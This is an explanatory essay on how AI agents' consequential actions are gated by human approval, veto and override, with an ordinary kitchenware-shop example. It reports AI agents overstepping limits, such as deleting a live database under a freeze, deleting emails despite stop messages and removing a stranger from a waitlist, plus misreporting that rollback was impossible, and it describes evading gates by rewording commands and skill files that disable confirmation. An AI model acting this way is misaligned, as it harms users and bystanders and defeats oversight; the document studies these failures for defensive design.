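# Human approval of consequential actions by AI agents: the agent as fallback, co-pilot or default

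## Agents, approvals and the three roles

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. With access to a company's bank account, for example, an agent can pay a late invoice rather than just explain how to pay it. Agents now send messages, spend money, delete data and change systems that other people rely on. Some of these actions are consequential, which means that a mistake would cause harm that is large, hard to undo, or falls on others. Someone therefore has to decide which actions need approval (a person's consent before the action runs), which a person may only stop or undo, and which the agent takes alone.

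An agent can have one of three roles. As a fallback, it steps in when a person does not act. As a co-pilot, it works beside a person who decides. As the default, it acts on its own and leaves the exceptions to a person. Writers use these names loosely, so this section first explains how the system works and where a person can intervene.

### How an agent acts

An agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. The model cannot move money or delete a file itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and the details to run it with. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then produces another request or a final answer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls one such round a "turn" in the documentation for its agent-building kit, and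 the turns repeat until the model produces a response with no tool calls. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about the company's coding agent, calls the surrounding software the harness, which is the common engineering name.

A small company that sells kitchenware online might use an agent to pay suppliers and refund customers. An invoice for 4,200 euros arrives by email. The model outputs a request for the email's text, then one for the matching purchase order, and the harness fetches each. The amounts agree, so the model outputs a request to pay the invoice. No money has left the account yet. The request is a piece of text, which the harness can run, refuse, or hold until the company's bookkeeper has looked at it.

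A person can intervene in that gap between request and execution. Anthropic's kit lets developers attach "hooks", small programs that intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The harness can pause for a person's confirmation before every potentially consequential action. It can let the agent act and show a person the results before they become final. Or it can let the agent run alone, stopping the work and calling in a person only when it detects a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. The review treats autonomy as a setting of the harness that an operator can adjust for each task and tool.

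The company could also write "ask before large payments" into the model's instructions, but that safeguard depends on the model recognising a large payment and stopping. A rule in the harness applies to every request that passes through it, whatever the model produces.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates two properties that people often confuse: whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the design, and whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. The kitchenware company can require its bookkeeper to approve each transfer, but no setting can make money sent to a fraudster recoverable.

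### The three roles

With the agent as **fallback**, a person does the work by default, and the agent acts only when the person is absent, overloaded or failing. The bookkeeper pays the suppliers and handles the refunds. If she is ill on the day an invoice falls due, the agent pays it. If returns pile up after Christmas faster than she can process them, the agent takes the surplus. Cars already have a fallback of this kind in emergency braking, which can switch itself on when time is short and override the driver (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*).

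With the agent as **co-pilot**, the person and the agent work on the same task, and the person decides each consequential step. To pay an invoice, for example, the agent reads it, finds the purchase order and prepares the transfer, and the bookkeeper decides whether to release it. For a refund, the agent drafts the reply and suggests an amount, which the bookkeeper can change before the money goes out. When she is away, consequential steps wait until she returns.

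When the agent is the **default**, it acts on its own in ordinary cases, and a person is the fallback for exceptions. For example, the agent pays every invoice that matches a purchase order and refunds every ordinary return. The bookkeeper deals with the supplier whose bank details changed last week, or the customer who wants a fifth refund in a month.

This use of "fallback" can confuse readers, because the word very often means the person. In automated driving, it commonly refers to the driver who has to take the wheel when the system reaches its limits. De Winter and colleagues describe the same arrangement without using the word. The human delegates the task, supervises the automation and occasionally resumes manual control. The automation is therefore the default and the driver is the fallback, whereas an agent in the fallback role acts only if a person fails. When a text doesn't specify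 who the fallback is, readers can check who acts when nothing goes wrong.

### Two older scales

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and computers long before language models existed. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls remotely. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The scale's ten levels correspond to the three roles roughly as follows.

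| Level | What the computer does | Nearest role for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Co-pilot |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Co-pilot |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Co-pilot |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Co-pilot |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Default |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Default |
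| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | Default |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person | Default, with exceptions easily hidden |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | None: nobody handles the exceptions |

For approvals, the important difference between levels 5 and 6 is what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the bookkeeper never looks at her screen, the agent holds the payment at level 5 but sends it at level 6.

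The scale most used for today's agents turns the question round and grades what is left for the user to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they distinguish five user roles:

1. An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its part at any point.
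3. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take direct control.
4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature.
5. An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all.

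Feng and colleagues argue that the choice among these is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. To support this, they sketch how an agent with the same model and tools would handle one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at each of the five levels. A weak model that runs unattended on a simple job has more autonomy than a strong one that must consult its user before every action.

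The operator's and the collaborator's agents are both co-pilots. Feng and colleagues consider the "copilot" metaphor apt for the operator level and list Microsoft Copilot there, but a product's name doesn't show its level, and they place GitHub Copilot Agent at the consultant level. The co-pilot role is also broader than the operator level, since it includes an agent that prepares a whole month's payments and waits for the bookkeeper to release each one. The consultant's agent could be a co-pilot or a default, depending on whether its consequential steps wait for an answer. "Approver" is the name most likely to mislead, because the agent makes most of the decisions alone. It is the default for routine steps and a co-pilot for the few that need a signature. The observer's agent resembles a default, except that the person can deal with an exception only by shutting the agent down entirely.

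Neither scale has a clear place for an agent that acts only when the person does not. An agent at the operator level also stays in the background while the user does the work, but it acts when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion. A fallback agent acts because the user is not there to do either. On the older scale, the kitchenware company's fallback agent would be at level 1 for most of the year and move to level 7 on the day the bookkeeper fell ill, and a single level can't describe that change or what triggers it.

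Sheridan and Verplank's distinction between "sharing" and "trading" control suits the case better than their levels do. In a passage quoted by de Winter and colleagues, they say that human and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times. A fallback agent trades control with the person it backs up. Engineers of remote-controlled vehicles in the 1970s were already familiar with the idea of a computer that stands ready to take over from a failing operator. Inagaki adds that any trade raises the questions of when control passes, to whom, and who decides that it should. An agent that can itself judge the bookkeeper to be "failing" has much more power than one would guess from how rarely it acts.

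The gap could matter in practice, because organisations have started to base risk ratings on these levels. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, ask the assessor to pick one of the five user roles, and map operator and collaborator to low risk, consultant and approver to medium, and observer to high. An assessor who considered only the fallback agent's ordinary days would pick "operator" and record a low autonomy risk, even though the agent pays invoices when nobody is watching. The framework would still place this agent in the highest tier, because full authority to execute transactions puts a system there whatever its autonomy level, but it might underrate a fallback agent with less obvious powers.

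### One product, several roles

An agent's role can differ from one kind of action to another, so the same product can hold several roles at once. The kitchenware company might reasonably make its agent the default for refunds under 50 euros and a co-pilot for supplier payments. It might also make the agent the fallback for suppliers' questions, which the bookkeeper normally answers, so that the agent replies only if the bookkeeper hasn't done so within two days.

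Pilots have shared work with automation this way for decades. Inagaki describes how they usually control both the course and the vertical path during take-off. They may hand the vertical path to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Inagaki also reports a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that divides a single task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, with a level of automation for each. The company's agent can read and match every invoice without being asked, while still needing a person's approval for the payment.

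Software developers draw similar distinctions in a survey. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) collected 1,535 responses from 448 developers and coded each for the highest autonomy the developer would accept from AI on a given task. In the median response, AI may produce the work, but it takes effect only after the developer explicitly approves it. In 10% of responses, the developer would let AI proceed subject to an optional veto, and in 16% they would accept full automation. For design and human-facing work, most would accept only advice. These are stated preferences, and developers may well grant AI more or less autonomy when they are busy.

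A single autonomy level for a whole product therefore leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents agents already in use, rates each one on Feng and colleagues' scale. It also records which actions need approval, whether one consent covers all the actions that follow, and whether the user can withdraw that consent. For a company about to connect an agent to its bank account, these details are more useful than the autonomy level.

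### Two ways a reviewer can err

An agent's settings show only its intended role. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or the company's policy states. A bookkeeper who clicks "approve" on every payment as a formality has turned the agent from a co-pilot into a default without anyone deciding that it should become one.

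Two rates measure how well a human or automated reviewer performs. The **miss rate** is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through. If the agent prepares 20 fraudulent or incorrect payments in a year and the bookkeeper releases 3 of them, her miss rate is 15%. The **false block rate** is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. If the agent also prepares 1,000 sound payments and she holds back 40, her false block rate is 4%. Both rates are needed because a reviewer could reduce the miss rate to zero by refusing everything, or the false block rate to zero by approving everything.

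The miss rate is the harder one to measure, because a company may learn about a bad payment months later or never. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a direct test in which the company gives the reviewer materially incorrect proposals, which the software blocks before they can take effect, and counts how many the reviewer catches. It also lists signs that are easier to collect, such as how long approvals take and how often the reviewer edits or rejects a proposal. These signs are harder to interpret, because a bookkeeper who rejects almost nothing may have a very good agent or may have stopped reading the proposals.

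## Which actions count as consequential

Human approval makes most sense for consequential actions. An agent may make half a dozen tool calls to pay one invoice, and a bookkeeper who had to approve them all might save no work by using it. Whether an action is consequential depends on the size of the harm it could do, whether it can be reversed and how it affects others. These count separately because an action often rates high on one and low on another.

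Suppose the kitchenware company's agent rewrites a product description in the website's project files. The files have a version history, so anyone can restore the old text in seconds. Next, the agent posts publicly that a competitor's pans are unsafe. The bookkeeper can delete the post, but the people who have read it will still know what it said. Finally, the agent buys 3 euros of postage for a parcel that has already shipped. The company can't recover the money, but the loss hardly matters.

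A sensible policy sets a minimum size of harm, below which the agent acts alone even if the action is hard to undo. Without that minimum, a strict reading of "hard to undo" would make that postage consequential. Suppose the bookkeeper costs 30 euros an hour, needs a minute per check, and would find one wrong purchase in a hundred. Checking a hundred purchases would cost 50 euros and save 3. The policy also needs a cap on the total harm, since a 3-euro mistake repeated a thousand times costs 3,000 euros.

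Above that minimum, one bad feature should be enough to make an action consequential. Liu and colleagues use the same principle in their risk framework, though they rate whole agents rather than single actions. They score up to twelve properties from 1 to 3, including reversibility, the sensitivity of the data, and "blast radius", which is how widely a failure could spread. Any agent with a single 3 goes in the highest tier. If the scores were averaged, an agent with a 3 for reversibility and a 1 for the other eleven properties would get about 1.2 and look safe.

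Whether an action is consequential is separate from whether the user authorised it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) includes examples of both in a simulated day of errands. The agent spends money when it books a ride to the airport, but the user requested the ride. It also phones the airport to confirm the flight, which does almost no harm but is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Approval is most valuable when an action is consequential and its authorisation is in doubt.

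### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A log of deleted files might meet the first condition and fail the other two.

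From these conditions they derive five classes, each with a suggested rule. Applied to the kitchenware company, the classes might look like this:

| Class | What undoing takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an invoice | Act alone |
| Restorable | Putting back the saved state | Editing an unpublished product page | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ordering stock that the supplier takes back for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
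| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing the bookkeeper's access to the bank | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Emailing the customer list to a stranger | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Undoing an agent's action can cause harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased both the agent's edit and the second writer's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the later work. When both edits were on the same line, that method left the file unchanged for someone to sort out.

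An action could also be reversible when the agent takes it but irreversible by the time anyone checks it. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a messaging app that lets users retract a message for only two minutes. Similarly, an order is easy to cancel before it ships, but afterwards the buyer has to return the goods.

People find reversibility hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues asked trained annotators to classify recordings of actions on a phone. The first two annotators of each recording agreed on the action's reversibility only 55.5% of the time, but they agreed on its overall impact 95.0% of the time. Impact meant whether they would let an agent do it automatically, want to confirm it first, or insist on doing it themselves. Some of that gap is expected because reversibility had five possible answers and impact had three. Still, a company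 may get more consistent answers by asking staff which actions they want to confirm than which ones they could undo.

### Old branches and the wrong job

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, includes two hard cases adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Developers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a shared server. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

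The user may have meant only the local branches. Deleting the remote ones could destroy colleagues' work, so the action is consequential by every criterion, and the request doesn't clearly cover it. If the user had named the remote branches to delete, the deletion would have been just as destructive, but the request would have served as approval. For this reason, Claude Code's automated check interprets requests strictly and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

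In the other case, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. The user had authorised the cancellation of one particular job, but the agent guessed which one.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mistake by giving agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations fitted the name. When the search listed both reservations, only 6 of 36 earlier agents cancelled one anyway in more than half of their runs. When it showed only one but gave the total as two, 23 did. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, never acted in either situation. But when the search returned one reservation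 and no sign of another, each acted in at least 93% of runs.

That last result is hard to blame on the models, because an agent that sees the same thing whether one record matches or two can avoid the error only by asking every time. Changing the search tool is a better remedy. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then tried a lookup that also asked for the street and returned an account only if it matched. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had without the second customer, if the user knew the street and gave it truthfully.

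### The gym and the deleted database

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. According to an Australian Signals Directorate notice (ASD, 2026), which cites an ABC News report of 10 August, the man had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it.

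The harm was small, since the stranger lost only a place in a queue for an exercise class. The cancellation was still consequential because the loss fell on someone who had no say in it. For the same reason, the user's approval would not have been enough. He could agree to spend his own money, but he had no right to give away a stranger's place. ASD recommends that a person review and approve what agents do, particularly where other users may be involved. That would help if the reviewer were careful and fair, but a user who wants a place in the class has a reason not to protect someone else's. The booking system should have refused the cancellation no matter who requested it.

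The harm was potentially much larger in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze on changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

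It was also reversible, although Lemkin did not know this at first. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. A backup is of little use to someone who believes it doesn't exist. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source on whether the damage can be repaired, so companies should test recovery before they rely on it.

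Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, among other changes. If an agent deletes a development database while building an app, the customers' records are still in the live one. A company can sometimes make an action less consequential in this way instead of asking a person to approve it.

### Sorting by tool

A system has to sort actions before they run to apply any of these distinctions. The simplest method is a standing rule for each tool that allows everything the tool does, requires approval for it, or forbids it. The kitchenware company might let the agent read email freely, require approval for the payment tool, and forbid the tool that closes accounts. Such rules are fast and predictable, and the bookkeeper can read the whole list in a minute.

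Rules that classify actions by tool go wrong when one tool can do both harmless and harmful things. The same payment tool can send 3 euros or 30,000, and a command line can do almost anything. Whether closing a browser tab loses work depends on the browser and the type of text field. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Text in an ordinary text box survived in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

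Someone also has to label the tools. Many tools connect to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets tool makers mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their five classes and found that they differed from their own draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. If approval were required from the "compensable" class upwards, relying on the hints would skip it for 20 tools that need it under the ratings and require it for 41 that don't. The ratings are also unreliable, since only 75 of the 148 that one of the two authors reviewed with AI assistance stayed in the same class.

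### A model that labels the tools

Yan tried using a language model to do the labelling. Yan selected 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool by what it can do (spend, send or delete, for example), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. The model and the people both worked from the tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the people's main action label 90% of the time and their full set of action labels 69% of the time.

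Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, such as "never delete anything". With the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. These figures are like a miss rate and a false block rate, but they count tools rather than actions. If an agent uses a mislabelled tool every day, a single labelling error can let harmful actions through repeatedly.

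One remedy is to refer a tool to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. This reduced the share of tools that could wrongly go unreviewed from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that the system interrupted from 4% to 7%. The gain was small because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below Yan's confidence threshold. Even when a tool is referred, the person may still approve the action.

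The labels were also unstable for difficult tools. Yan had the model label ten of them ten times each, and the action labels changed between runs for five of the tools. Ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time. Everyday tools might therefore produce fewer errors than this deliberately hard selection. But Yan did not test tools with misleading descriptions, which could produce many more errors.

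### Sorting by the arguments of the call

The arguments of a tool call are its details, such as the amount, the recipient or the destination. The kitchenware company's 50-euro limit on refunds is a rule about the amount. A rule about the recipient could hold for approval any payment to an account number that the company has never paid before. Claude Code has a rule about file location, which lets edits inside the project folder run without further checks because the user can review them through version control. Yan suggests that such rules could develop from the user's approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the system could offer to allow that recipient in future and keep asking about new ones.

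These rules are as predictable as a list of tools and much more precise, but they can use only the information they are given. The command to cancel the wrong job would have contained a valid job name, but a name doesn't necessarily reveal the owner, so the rule would have to look the owner up to catch the error. Limits on single actions also miss harmless-looking steps that add up to a forbidden result, such as ten refunds of 49 euros to the same customer.

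Rules that match text are especially easy to get wrong. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi therefore advise against relaxing a control just because a command contains no obviously dangerous word. Their rules classify each tool by the worst it can do, and lower the class only for narrow forms of the call that someone has described in advance. This is safer, but the bookkeeper will have to approve some harmless calls that nobody described.

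### Sorting by a model's judgment of the effect

A model can also assess what each proposed action would do in context. The branch case depends on what the user meant by "clean up", which no list of tools or limit on amounts could settle. A model can take the wording of the request into account, and it can assess a script that the agent has just written and no existing rule covers.

A model can also misread the request. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, its automated check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) had not asked for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Models can also be too cautious. The five that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 tended to overestimate the impact of actions on a phone, which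 would produce many unnecessary permission prompts. Current models may well do better, but each judgment still takes time and money that a fixed rule does not.

Claude Code combines the three methods to reduce that overhead. A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, the folder rule lets through edits inside the project, and a model judges the rest. Because the model comes last, a careless rule earlier on can let dangerous actions bypass it. Many users had, for convenience, allowed the agent to run any Python script, which can do almost anything. Claude Code therefore suspends such blanket permissions when a user turns the automated check on.

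## Approval, veto and override: how each one works

Once a company knows which actions are consequential, it must choose how a person will control them. The four kinds of control differ in when the person can act and what happens if the person does nothing.

| Control | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action runs | The action doesn't run |
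| Veto | During a set waiting period | The action runs when the period ends |
| Interruption | While the agent is working | The agent carries on |
| Reversal | After the action has run | The result stands |

Interruption and reversal are both forms of override, a person's act of stopping, replacing or reversing what the agent is doing or has done.

The last column matters most when the person is busy. Suppose that, in the kitchenware company's year of 1,000 sound payments and 20 bad ones, the bookkeeper never looks at one request in ten. If payments need her approval, about 100 sound payments and 2 bad ones get stuck. If she only has a veto, those payments all go out on time, including the 2 bad ones. A veto might therefore suit orders for packing tape, because running out stops the company shipping and a wrong order costs little.

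A veto also needs a waiting period in which someone can see the planned action and stop it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts actions into autonomous, notify and approve tiers. Actions in the "notify" tier go ahead with the operator's awareness. If the agent pays at once and then tells the bookkeeper, she has no veto and can only try to get the money back. A two-hour window that opens at 11 p.m. is little better, because she is unlikely to see the notice in time.

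Interruption can leave a job half done. If the bookkeeper stops the agent after 25 of 40 refunds, someone has to work out which customers have been refunded. A stop may also not take effect until the agent's next step. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can forbid a tool while the agent is working, but the new rule applies from the next tool call. And people might not notice trouble early enough to intervene. Reversal comes later than interruption and works only for actions that can be undone.

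### An approval gate, step by step

Approval takes the most machinery. Products differ in the details, but a well-built gate would handle the 4,200-euro invoice roughly like this:

1. **The harness intercepts the call.** The model outputs a request to pay, and the harness holds it. In Anthropic's agent-building kit, the company's own hooks run first and can refuse the call outright.
2. **It applies the rules.** Claude Code looks for a matching "deny" rule, then an "ask" rule, then an "allow" rule, and the first match decides. A broad ban therefore beats a narrow permission. If the company forbids all foreign payments, a rule that allows payments to one Italian supplier does nothing. For rules that depend on the details of a call, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* lets a developer supply a function that decides case by case.
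3. **It pauses the run and saves its state.** In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns a saved state from which the same run can resume. Without one, the agent would have to start again and might propose a different payment. The wait can be long: Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes approvals that stay open for months or years without keeping an agent running.
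4. **It shows the request to a person.** AWS recommends including a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. The bookkeeper should also see the invoice itself, because the reasoning comes from the same model that proposed the payment and may repeat its mistake.
5. **The person decides.** LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide to another agent-building kit, offers four responses: approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer directly if the agent has asked a question.
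6. **The harness checks the arguments again.** If the bookkeeper changes the amount, the new figure should pass the same rules as the old one. The world may have changed too, for example if a colleague has already paid the invoice.
7. **The action runs**, and the harness returns the result to the model.
8. **The harness keeps a record.** AWS advises logging the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. The log should also keep the exact request that the reviewer saw, or nobody can later tell what "approved" referred to.

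Small design choices at the fifth step can change what an answer means. Claude Code lets users attach a comment to "Yes" or "No". A comment on "Yes" reaches the model only after the action has run, so if a bookkeeper answered "yes, but pay only half" through such a prompt, the agent would pay the full amount. A comment on "No" goes to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the agent keeps working. In the main conversation, a "No" without a comment stops the turn.

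The sixth step is easy to leave out, but without it a developer might approve a harmless script that the agent, or another program, then alters before it runs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email, calendar and files, guards against this by limiting each approval to one exact command in one folder with one set of environment settings, according to its *Exec approvals advanced*. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to a snapshot of that file. It refuses to run the command if the file has changed since, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. It also refuses if it can't identify exactly one file.

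### When nobody answers

Approval requests need a time limit. In OpenClaw, they expire after 30 minutes by default, and an expired request counts as a denial. Expiry also prevents people from approving an outdated request, such as a payment that made sense on Monday but no longer does on Friday.

AWS lists approval without a timeout as a common mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is usually not to pay. But suppose the agent finds that the website is selling a 90-euro pan for 9 euros and asks to take the page down. Every hour without an answer costs the company money, so it might be better to let the agent take the page down and have a person review the change afterwards.

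OpenClaw has one setting for approval requests that nobody answers and a separate one for requests that can't reach anybody. In the second case, it denies the action by default, but an operator can choose to let commands on a trusted list run. With that looser setting, a network fault can remove a check that otherwise works.

The request also has to reach someone authorized to answer it. OpenClaw can forward requests to chat services such as Slack and Telegram, where a whole group may see them. In a Telegram group, only users on a list of approvers can approve or deny. The kitchenware company would need to add a deputy to that list before the bookkeeper goes on holiday. The deputy should also know the suppliers, because a warehouse manager who never sees an invoice could answer quickly but would have little basis for spotting a bad one.

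### How much one approval covers

A single approval can also cover many actions, which saves the bookkeeper time but lets the agent take actions she never saw.

| Unit | What the bookkeeper approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One action | This payment of 4,200 euros | She has to answer every time |
| A plan | "Match this month's invoices and pay those that agree" | The agent's calls may depart from the plan |
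| A batch | A list of 30 payments | One bad payment is easy to overlook |
| A spending limit | Up to 500 euros a week on packaging | Any purchase under the limit goes through, however foolish |
| A standing rule | All refunds under 50 euros | It covers cases that nobody had in mind |

A batch is easier to enforce than a plan. The harness can compare each payment with the approved list, but it can't easily tell whether a payment fits a plan's wording, such as "those that agree". A company can avoid this problem by approving the plan first and then the resulting list of payments. With a spending limit, the harness has to keep a running total across every tool that can spend money.

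People can create a standing rule with one click. When Claude Code asks to run a program's tests, the options include "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any ending. The second saves a rule that also applies to future sessions on the same project. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Claude Code offers these broader options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow, so users don't agree to anything they haven't seen.

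Some standing rules only require the agent to ask, so the person still has to make the decision each time. Most of the rules that Yan's participants wrote were of this kind.

In a larger organisation, several people may write rules for the same agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes settings for the user, the project and the organisation, with some organisation-wide rules that projects can't override. The kitchenware company's owner could forbid the agent to close accounts and let the bookkeeper set the refund limit.

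### The inbox deletion

All of these controls depend on the harness to enforce them. An instruction to the model is a weaker safeguard, as a well-publicised accident showed in February 2026.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been using OpenClaw to sort a small "toy" inbox. It worked well for weeks, so she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to".

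The agent began deleting messages anyway. Yue told it to stop twice, in different words, but neither message worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X. She ran to the Mac mini that was running the agent and killed its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central. Her post drew close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

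Yue said the real inbox was too big. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness compresses the older text into a shorter version, a process called compaction. Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction, but she wasn't sure this was the full explanation. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

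Either way, Yue's request to wait was only text in a conversation. If the harness had required approval for every deletion, the emails would have been safe even if the agent lost the instruction. An emergency stop shouldn't depend on the user's phrasing, but Yue's messages telling the agent to stop may have. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop".

Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote itself a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval before acting. It saved the rule in a memory file, which survives compaction, so the rule is harder to lose. But it is still an instruction, which works only if the model follows it.

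Enforced gates also have gaps. Claude Code's rules for commands match the text of the command, so a rule against "git push", which uploads code to a shared server, doesn't stop the same operation written as "git -C . push". Anthropic advises users who need a firm boundary to add a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, however the agent words its command. Users can also forbid a whole tool, in which case Claude Code hides it from the model.

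### Skill files that tell agents not to ask

Users don't write all of their agent's instructions. Many agents also use "skills", reusable packages of instructions that people share online, and load one when a task matches its description. The kitchenware company might download a skill for paying suppliers and never notice that it includes an instruction to proceed without asking for approval.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that loosen or tighten human oversight. A line that loosens it might tell the agent to act without approval or skip a safeguard. They labelled 2,097 passages by hand, with an AI model as a second coder for 1,000 of them, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

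About 88,000 skills, or 5.8%, contained at least one loosening line, and 16.9% contained at least one tightening line. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally rather than only in specific situations, such as automated tests. The most common kind, at 33.9%, was an instruction to use options such as "--yes", which stop a program from asking for confirmation. Another 27.4% were instructions to skip confirmation with the user, and 16.0% were instructions to keep going.

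These counts are probably too low. The classifier found only 61% of the loosening lines in a test set, and Sanko and Tian estimate that the phrases they used to select passages captured about a third of such lines, though that estimate is very uncertain. But many of the lines are mild. Installing a software package without a prompt is much less consequential than paying a supplier without one. The study also did not test whether agents obey the files.

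Risky skills were more likely to loosen oversight. Among skills with any of the selected phrases, 38.8% of those that used "sudo", a command that runs programs with an administrator's powers, had a line loosening oversight, compared with 16.7% of the others. Part of this gap arises because the "sudo" skills contained more language about oversight in general. After controlling for the amount of this language, their odds of containing a loosening line were still 1.7 times as high.

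A skill that contains "pay without asking" can cancel an instruction to ask. It can't open a gate in the harness, though it can sometimes lead the agent to bypass one. For instance, the option "--no-verify" makes Git, which tracks versions of code, skip checks it would otherwise run before saving a change. The command still passes through the harness, which can block it if someone has written a rule for that option.

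Companies could also screen skills before installing them, but the two security scanners that Sanko and Tian tested were poor at this. The better one caught 46% of loosening lines, and only 27% of its flags were correct. It even flagged lines like "do not auto-approve". When the researchers asked the same underlying model directly about oversight, it caught 61%, and 71% of its flags were correct. The scanners checked for malicious content, but most loosening lines are there for convenience.

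### Simple checks before an action

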